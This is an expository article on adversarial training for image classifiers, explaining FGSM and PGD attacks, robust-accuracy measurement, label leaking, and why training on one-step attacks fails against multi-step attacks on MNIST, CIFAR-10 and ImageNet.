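# Adversarial training: why one-step training fails against stronger attacks, and why training on several attacks does not protect against unseen ones

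## Adversarial examples, attacks and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attack alters the training inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from them with their correct labels. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, after they found that changes too small for a person to notice could turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Models trained on quick, one-step attacks often fail against slower attacks that take many small steps. Training on the slower attacks fixes much of this problem, but only for the kind and size of change covered in training.

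An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet had labelled the original correctly, but it labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. No pixel had changed by more than about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

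Such inputs are a security problem wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, as with spam and malware filters. They also matter where nobody means harm, because deliberately searching for failures checks the worst case much better than random testing does. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a system that fails once in a billion tries would pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time.

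### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, here the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters θ, which training adjusts to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is small when the model gives the true label y a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

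Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and computes the input gradient ∇ₓL, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the loss.

Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, including many dog breeds.

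### What the attacker may change

Without some limit the task is trivial, since an attacker could swap the picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore fix a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the attacker may make to an input. Usually S contains all changes up to a budget ε, and the budget needs a measure of size. Three are common:

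- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single entry of the change: max |δᵢ|
- the ℓ2 norm, its Euclidean length: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)
- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel a little. An ℓ1 budget suits large changes to a few pixels, and ℓ2 lies between the two. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for comparing defences, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 instead, and write the 8/255 budget as ε = 8.

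Neither of these sets of allowed changes contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Shifting every entry by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who keeps to the ℓ2 limit can change a single entry by 0.5, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A model that resists every change in one set may therefore still fail on changes in the other.

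Another type of perturbation slightly rotates or shifts the whole image. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixel values drastically, so no pixel norm describes the change well. Researchers instead limit the angle of the rotation and the distance of the shift.

The limit on the perturbation has to be small enough that the image's true label doesn't change. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, while a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They concede that norm limits describe real attackers poorly, but argue that a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail a more realistic one.

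Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the model, including its parameters, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters. In a transfer attack, which is one black-box method, the attacker computes the change on their own model and applies it to the target, which often makes the same mistake. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist attacks with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their hardest white-box attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when the changes came from an independently trained copy of the model, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues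 recommend white-box tests because a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

### How attacks search the set

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. That took a costly numerical optimisation for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

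x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The "sign" function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel changes by the full budget. The attack brightens a pixel if brightening raises the loss and darkens it if darkening does.

Suppose a model computes the score 2a − 3b + 0.7 from two pixels, a and b, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a picture of a cat with a = b = 0.5, the score is 1 − 1.5 + 0.7 = +0.2, so the model correctly answers "cat". To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score by decreasing a and increasing b. With ε = 0.1, the sign step changes the pixels to (0.4, 0.6). The score is then 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.7 = −0.3, and the model answers "dog".

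The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3). Each additional pixel with a weight of similar size would lower the score further, while the ℓ∞ size of the change would stay at 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in this way: in an image with hundreds of pixels, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. When they attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Random noise is far less effective. If the attacker chose the direction of each pixel's change by coin toss, the result would be the worst case one time in four for the two-pixel model, and almost never for a linear model of a 784-pixel MNIST image.

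In the same example, the best attack depends on the norm. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, it moves along the gradient itself, and the score ends at about −0.16. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.1, it changes only b, the pixel with the larger weight, and the score ends at −0.1.

A variant of FGSM aims at a particular wrong answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the label that the model considers least likely for the image, y_LL, and stepped so as to lower the loss for that label:

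x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by the same three researchers, introduced this target. On ImageNet, an attack without a target may merely make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely label is usually very different from the correct one, so an attack that targets it could, for example, make the model label a dog as an aeroplane.

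For a linear model the sign step is exactly the worst ℓ∞ change, because the slopes are the same everywhere. A neural network's loss bends. The slope at the original image may no longer hold by the end of a full-sized step, and a more harmful input may lie in a direction that the first gradient gave no hint of. The basic iterative method therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

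x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

"Clip" moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step, on a scale of 0 to 255, and took ten steps when ε was 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is almost the same procedure with a different start:

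x₀ = x + a random change from S,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each coordinate of the change to the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and projection shortens any change that exceeds the budget. The random start lets the attacker repeat the search from other points and keep the most harmful result.

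### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, an input would count only if no change in S could make the model misclassify it. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard (no known method scales to large cases), even for networks with a single layer. Papers instead report the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can fail even when a better search would have found one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

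The bound can be loose. With the same perturbation budget, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% against PGD with twenty, because the search improved. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested published models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Of 49 models without random components, 48 scored lower than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while one MNIST model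 fell from 64.25% to zero.

Some of these overestimates come from gradient masking, where a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer lead attacks to them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a model. The test plants an adversarial example in a slightly modified copy of the model and checks whether the attack finds it. If the attack does not, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness.

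AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also uses it. Like the results of other attacks, its results are upper bounds on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built other ensembles of attacks and improved on the best evaluation then known for 29 of 45 top defences on RobustBench.

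A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no change in S alters the model's answer for a given input. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, 93.96% of the test images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack and a proof covered 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The bounds are rarely this close, because most proofs guarantee a much lower accuracy than the accuracy measured under attack.

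When an attacker can choose among several perturbation types, a single robust accuracy is not enough. Suppose that, out of ten test images, small changes to every pixel defeat a model on the first two, and rotations defeat it on the third and fourth. Robust accuracy is 80% for each type, and so is the average. An attacker who picks the worse type for each image defeats the model on four, which leaves 60%. This is the union accuracy, and it can never exceed the lowest of the separate robust accuracies. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, regard it as the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to use only one type.

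### Four meanings of "unseen attack"

Papers often report that a model withstands, or fails against, attacks that it never met in training. The phrase covers four quite different situations.

In the mildest case, a new attack searches the same perturbation set that training used, but more thoroughly. It may take more steps, start from more points, or avoid using gradients. If it succeeds where the earlier attack failed, the model was already vulnerable and the earlier measurement overstated its robust accuracy.

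Adversarial training may not protect a model against a larger budget than the one used in training, because the attacker can then reach inputs that training never covered. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply once the attack's budget slightly exceeded that value. Kurakin and colleagues found that training with a fixed ε made their networks robust only at that value, so they drew ε at random for each training image.

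The attack may also use another perturbation type, such as a rotation against a model that trained on small pixel changes. According to Carlini and colleagues, if the developers claimed resistance only to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that set does not refute that claim, but it may still show that the defence is of little practical use.

An attacker may also combine types in one input. Tramèr and Boneh define a mixture in which a share β of the budget goes to one type and the remaining 1 − β to another, for instance half the permitted pixel noise on top of half the permitted rotation. Union accuracy does not cover this attacker, because it only considers attacks that use one type at a time. In the two-pixel example, blending gains the attacker nothing. The full ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by 0.5 and the full ℓ1 budget by 0.3, so a blend lowers it by 0.5β + 0.3(1 − β),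 which is never more than the 0.5 from ℓ∞ alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this holds in general for linear models and pairs of norm-limited changes, but not for pixel noise combined with rotations.

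## The first adversarial training and its failure against multi-step attacks

Adversarial training began as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary images. Developers already trained image classifiers on slightly deformed copies of the training images so that the models would learn to ignore the deformations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper that gave adversarial examples their name, Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient because the deformations are chosen the same way throughout training, regardless of the model's current mistakes. An attack on the current model instead finds inputs near each image that the model still gets wrong.

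Szegedy and colleagues could not compute exactly the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, so they minimised the sum

c·|r| + L(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the model gives the wrong label a higher probability. The number c sets the balance between them. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They also had to search for a suitable c, so each adversarial example took many gradient computations.

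Szegedy and colleagues then trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on the original images mixed with a pool of adversarial examples. They replaced a random part of the pool with new examples throughout training. The network's error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. They did not report attacking the trained network, so the experiment did not show whether it had become harder to fool.

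### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets close to nearly every image, where ordinary data almost never fall. If so, only a careful search could find them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, which also led them to an attack that needs much less computation.

A unit in a neural network starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. As in the two-pixel example, the sign step shifts this sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For n weights with a mean absolute size of m, the shift is

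ε · m · n

For a 784-pixel MNIST image, with a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the weighted sum shifts by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Doubling the image's height and width would quadruple the shift if the mean absolute weight stayed the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks behave much like a single weighted sum, because designers prefer units that respond linearly, which make networks easier to train. If the argument is right, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and FGSM, which takes one step along the signs of the gradient, should reach them. They tested FGSM on MNIST with a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When they moved an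 image gradually along the FGSM direction, the wrong answers also formed long unbroken stretches instead of isolated points.

The explanation also fits the fact that adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that all resemble the same linear classifier should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the maxout network and gave the altered images to a classifier with a single linear layer. When both models were wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a model whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%.

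Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested FGSM's assumption that a network is roughly linear near the original image. Many networks divide their input space into a large number of regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. They computed every point where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one region into another. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along the line, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

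So a network is far from linear over the distance the attack covers. The arithmetic for a single weighted sum still holds, and one step still fools most undefended networks. But one step can miss changes within the same budget that would do more harm. This matters when the training examples come from FGSM.

### One-step training on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first worked out what training on FGSM examples does to logistic regression, a linear model with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. The model computes the score w·x + b, and its answer is correct when the product y(w·x + b) is positive. This product is the margin. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is small for a large positive margin. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. Training on the worst case therefore means minimising

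log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

In the earlier two-pixel example, the weights are 2 and −3 and the cat picture has a margin of 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the attack subtracts 0.5, which leaves a margin of −0.3. The loss rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The new term resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay penalises large weights however well the model is doing, but the adversarial term sits inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the model is confident. For a cat image with a margin of 10, subtracting 0.5 from the margin raises the loss by only about 0.00003. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well for their maxout networks, while a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with an error of more than 5% on its training images.

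Logistic regression can gain little from adversarial training. Its slope is the same everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training image and still give different scores to different images. A network with a hidden layer can do both if it has enough units, although training may not find suitable weights.

For neural networks, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived an approximate counterpart of the ε‖w‖₁ term. They wrote the goal as a game in two parts: choose the parameters that minimise the loss after an attacker has chosen the change that maximises it. They then treated the loss around each image as a straight line. Under that assumption the worst ℓ∞ change is exactly the FGSM step, and the quantity to minimise becomes

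L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

One-step training thus approximately penalises a steep loss at the training image. The approximation is accurate only where the loss is close to linear, because the formula does not account for how the loss curves farther from the image. Lyu and colleagues measured robustness with random Gaussian noise rather than adversarial attacks. Under strong noise, a related penalty for ℓ2 changes cut a maxout network's error on MNIST from 2.42% to 1.29%.

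In their experiments with deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α = 0.5, which weighted both parts equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. They made new adversarial examples at every step, so the examples always targeted the current model. The update could not account for how the attack would change with the new parameters, because the sign function's slope is either zero or undefined. They also tried attacks without this limitation, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but these improved accuracy on clean images less.

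FGSM training lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial examples to decide when to stop training. The clean error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network's error was 1.14%, so the extra units alone did not explain the improvement.

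Adversarial training had a much larger effect on attacked images, cutting error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

To test whether any change to the images would be enough, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more networks on random noise of the same maximum size. One received +ε or −ε at random on each pixel, and the other received a random amount between those limits. Their error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence, because random changes to a weighted sum mostly cancel. In the 784-pixel example above, random signs would typically shift the sum by about 0.14 if the weights were all of similar size, while the attack shifts it by 3.9. Training on random noise therefore includes almost no examples of the changes an attacker would choose.

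These robustness figures all come from FGSM examples, some computed from the trained network's own gradients and others transferred from the original network. Goodfellow and colleagues reported no test against L-BFGS or any other multi-step attack. The transferred examples caused an error of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from the white-box attack. This is odd because an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who does not. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later cited this result as a hint that adversarially trained models might remain vulnerable to black-box attacks.

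### One-step training on ImageNet

MNIST is an easy dataset, and Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training would work at a realistic scale. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on ImageNet with 50 machines. Each machine processed a batch of 32 images at a time as follows:

1. Take 32 clean images from the training set.
2. Attack the first 16, using the network as it currently stands.
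3. Replace those 16 with their attacked versions and leave the other 16 clean.
4. Update the network on the mixed batch.

In the loss, each attacked image had a weight of 0.3 and each clean image a weight of 1, so the attacked half of the batch made up 23% of the total weight (4.8 of 20.8). Goodfellow and colleagues had used both the clean and the attacked version of every image and weighted the two equally.

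Kurakin and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in every batch because of batch normalisation, which helps large networks train by rescaling the values inside the network using their average and spread over the current batch. They considered this mixing important, though training also worked without clean images. The proportion of attacked images was a compromise. When they attacked all 32 images in a batch, accuracy on clean images was 76.3%, compared with 77.6% when they attacked half, and accuracy on attacked images was no better. Attacking only four images per batch still raised accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 8 from 27.8% to 69.4%.

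They drew ε at random for each attacked image so that the network would resist more than one budget. The values ranged from 0 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, with small values more likely than large ones. For training, they used the single-step attack towards the least likely label, which gave better results than most of the other one-step attacks they tried and avoids a flaw in FGSM known as label leaking. They also repeated the noise control from MNIST, with the same outcome. At ε = 8, networks trained on random noise classified 34% to 35% of FGSM examples correctly, slightly less than the 37.9% of an undefended network.

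The table shows the percentage of test images that Kurakin and colleagues' networks classified correctly under three attacks. On clean images, the adversarially trained network was right about 77.5% of the time and the undefended network about 78.4%.

| Attack used in the test | Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | Undefended | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
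| One step, least likely label | Trained | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, least likely label | Undefended | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, least likely label | Trained | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Basic iterative | Undefended | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative | Trained | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Against the attack used in training, at ε = 8, the trained network classified 74.5% of the images correctly, compared with 27.2% for the undefended network. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

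Against the iterative attacks, the benefit almost disappears. The iterative least-likely-label attack aims at the same kind of wrong label, with the same budget, but takes ten small steps at ε = 8 instead of one large one. It reduced the trained network's accuracy to 3.0% and the undefended network's to 1.8%. Under the basic iterative method, which raises the loss for the true label, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended network at every budget. At ε = 16, the trained network scored 23.2% and the undefended network 25.9%. With 50,000 test images, this gap is too large to be explained by the choice of images, though it could partly reflect differences between training runs. A second network trained the same way scored 21.0%.

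At ε = 8, the basic iterative method and the single step towards the least likely label were about equally effective against the undefended network, which still classified 26.4% and 27.2% of images correctly, respectively. The trained network classified 23.5% correctly under the iterative method but 74.5% under the single step. After training, the one-step attack was therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. Tramèr and colleagues later traced this to the way the training distorts the loss around each image.

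The 23.2% accuracy under the basic iterative method is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the iterative least-likely-label attack lowered that bound to 1.5%.

One-step training failed less badly on simple images. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, used Kurakin's method on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The trained network scored 96.7% under the one-step training attack and 60.2% under the basic iterative method, where an undefended network scored zero. A stronger optimisation-based attack fooled the trained network within the perturbation budget on 54 of 100 test images. One-step training therefore gave some protection against multi-step attacks, but much less than the one-step score suggested.

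Kurakin and colleagues found it reassuring that the iterative attacks that beat their network transferred poorly between models. They attacked one undefended Inception v3 network at ε = 16, then tested the successful examples on a second copy with different starting weights. The second copy misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples, 46% of the basic iterative examples and 13% of the iterative least-likely-label examples. An attacker without access to the model would thus have to rely on one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

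Later experiments contradicted this reasoning. Tramèr and colleagues showed that one-step changes computed on undefended networks often fooled the same trained network. Na and colleagues also found, on CIFAR-10, that iterative attacks transfer well between networks that have had the same kind of training. At ε = 16, a network trained with Kurakin's method scored 55.8% against iterative changes computed on an undefended network, but only 28.5% against those computed on a second network trained by the same method. An attacker who knows how the developers trained their model could therefore train a substitute the same way and use it to compute the changes.

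### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM itself for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on the budget. The attack was in effect helping the network. A proper measure of robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change each pixel, so the change carries information about that label. In the two-pixel example, the attack darkens a and brightens b for every cat, and does the reverse for every dog. A network that learns this pattern can infer the label from it without recognising the animal. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the example correctly when the attack uses the true label, but incorrectly when it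 does not.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack targeted the least likely label, which depends only on the network's own output. A network trained and tested with this target scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. Label leaking also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce more varied changes that are harder to recognise. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists the absence of label leaking as an advantage of training with PGD.

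Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing a defence using FGSM with the true label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead. But this version worked badly for training. A network trained on it classified only 40.9% of ordinary FGSM examples correctly at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for an undefended network. Training on FGSM with the true label gave 85.3%, though the leak inflates that figure. For training, they recommended a step towards either the least likely label or a random one.

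*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) takes the opposite view on which attack to train with. It compares FGSM with the least-likely-label and random-label versions and reports that FGSM does the most damage, both to a normally trained network and to networks trained on each of the three attacks. The paper therefore uses FGSM, since training needs strong attacks. The disagreement is over whether FGSM's extra strength outweighs the risk that the network learns to read the label from the change FGSM makes to the input.

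Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was rare there. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow's team had trained and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused. Label leaking inflates scores under one-step attacks, but it cannot be the main reason adversarial training fails against iterative ones, because the ImageNet network that fell to 3.0% had trained on examples made without the true label.

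### The first attempt to train on multi-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether training on iterative examples, which are stronger than one-step examples, would make an ImageNet network robust. It did not, and the network's accuracy on clean images dropped significantly. The method also required a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations for every attacked image.

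They suggested that resisting so many possible changes might take a much larger network, and their other experiments gave this some support. They varied the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number, and compared accuracy on attacked images with accuracy on clean ones. After one-step training, larger networks consistently kept more of their clean accuracy under one-step attacks, and those with twice the usual number of filters kept nearly all of it. Larger networks usually did better under iterative attacks too, but none came close to its clean accuracy.

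Kurakin and colleagues also replaced the network's standard units with ones whose response fades for large inputs, but this helped even less. With the strongest fading, accuracy under the iterative least-likely-label attack at ε = 4 rose from 8.0% to 25.8%. At ε = 16 it was only 2.4%, and under the basic iterative method it fell from 21.0% to 15.2%.

These results did not show whether multi-step training was unworkable in general or only too demanding for these networks on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues made it work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the following year.

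## Why one-step training weakens the attack instead of the vulnerability

Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network resisted the one-step attack used in training, but not a ten-step attack with the same budget and the same kind of target. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that training had reshaped the loss around each image so that the one-step attack now produced mostly harmless changes. Harmful changes still existed within the budget, and other attacks could find them.

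### Two ways to a low training loss

Ideally, adversarial training would find the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

One-step training replaces the worst change with the FGSM example, x_FGSM:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

The network's parameters determine both how well it classifies the attacked image and, through the gradient, which attacked image it gets. Training can therefore reach a low loss either by making the network classify harmful images correctly or by changing its gradient so that the attack produces harmless images.

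Tramèr and colleagues express this as two kinds of global minimum, both available if the network is flexible enough. At a robust minimum, no permitted change does much harm:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

At a degenerate minimum, the loss on the FGSM example is just as low, but a much worst change exists nearby:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y)

Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression has no degenerate minimum, because a single step along the sign of the gradient gives exactly the worst perturbation for a linear model. The one-step attack can miss the worst perturbation only if the loss curves within the perturbation budget.

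Each training update treats the current adversarial examples as fixed, so it does not optimize for a weaker attack. But once the attack is weak, the loss on its examples is low, and later updates do little to correct the network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

A one-dimensional example shows how the attack can miss. Suppose the input is a single number, the attacker may shift it by any δ from −1 to 1, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

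| Shift δ | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

At the original input, δ = 0, the loss is 0.10 and its slope is 0.5. If that slope continued, the loss at δ = 1 would be 0.60. The one-step attack therefore moves to δ = 1, where the loss is actually 0.05 and the model gives the true label a probability of 95%. At δ = −1, the loss is 3.0 and that probability is 5%.

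A robust model with a loss of 0.05 at every shift would have the same loss under the one-step attack as the vulnerable model, so training on the attacked examples does not favor the robust model. Adding the clean input to the training loss barely helps, because the vulnerable model's clean loss is also low, at 0.10.

An attacker can instead take a random half-step before computing the gradient. From δ = −0.5, the loss rises steeply to the left, so the remaining half-step reaches δ = −1, where the loss is 3.0. From δ = 0.5, the loss rises slightly to the left, so the attack returns to 0 and fails. The attack therefore succeeds half the time.

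Taking many small steps from the original input would not help here, because the attack would climb to the small peak at 0.1 and stay there. PGD, which starts from a random point, would succeed whenever it started left of −0.1, which would happen 45% of the time. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so a multi-step attack has many more ways around such a peak. That may be why Kurakin and colleagues' ten-step attack succeeded without a random start.

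### Evidence that the attack had become weaker

Tramèr and colleagues examined Kurakin's Inception v3 network and a second classifier, Inception ResNet v2, which they trained in the same way. On 1,000 random test images, they compared the losses reached by a one-step attack and an iterative attack. The one-step attack reached an average of 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an undefended Inception v3, and 7% on the one-step-trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. (The paper's phrase is "within 19%" of the optimum, but the figures make sense only as shares.) The iterative attack may not find the change that most increases the loss, so the true shares could be lower.

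They also compared the directions of the two attacks' changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The average fell from 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 to 0.02 for the trained one, so after training the one-step change was nearly at right angles to the change that a longer search found.

The loss became steeper around the images, with the average length of its gradient growing from 0.10 to 0.17. Flattening, which would have been a real improvement, therefore does not explain why the one-step attack failed. Lyu and colleagues' approximation, in which one-step training penalises a steep loss, did not hold here because this network's loss curved sharply close to the images.

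Multi-step training instead shrinks the gradient. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports that the squared length of the gradient on CIFAR-10 test images averaged 395.0 for an undefended network and 3.8 for one trained with PGD. The directions of the two shifts can be compared even though absolute values from different datasets cannot.

For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 changes, all at right angles to one another, that followed the gradient closely and fooled the network. In the one-step-trained Inception v3, with budgets of 10 or more on the scale of 0 to 255, they found none for about 80% of the images, so the gradient was useless to an attacker on most of them. For most of the remaining images, they found at least 90.

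On MNIST, training with FGSM weakened the attack even more. In two convolutional networks, FGSM's share of the iterative attack's loss fell from 17% and 25% to about zero. In a fully connected network, whose loss stayed close to linear, it fell only from 49% to 16%. Dropping random input pixels during training also limited the decline in one network, where the share fell from 25% to 8%, compared with 23% to 1% without dropped pixels. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that missing pixels made the training attacks more varied. They did not try dropping pixels on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy considerably.

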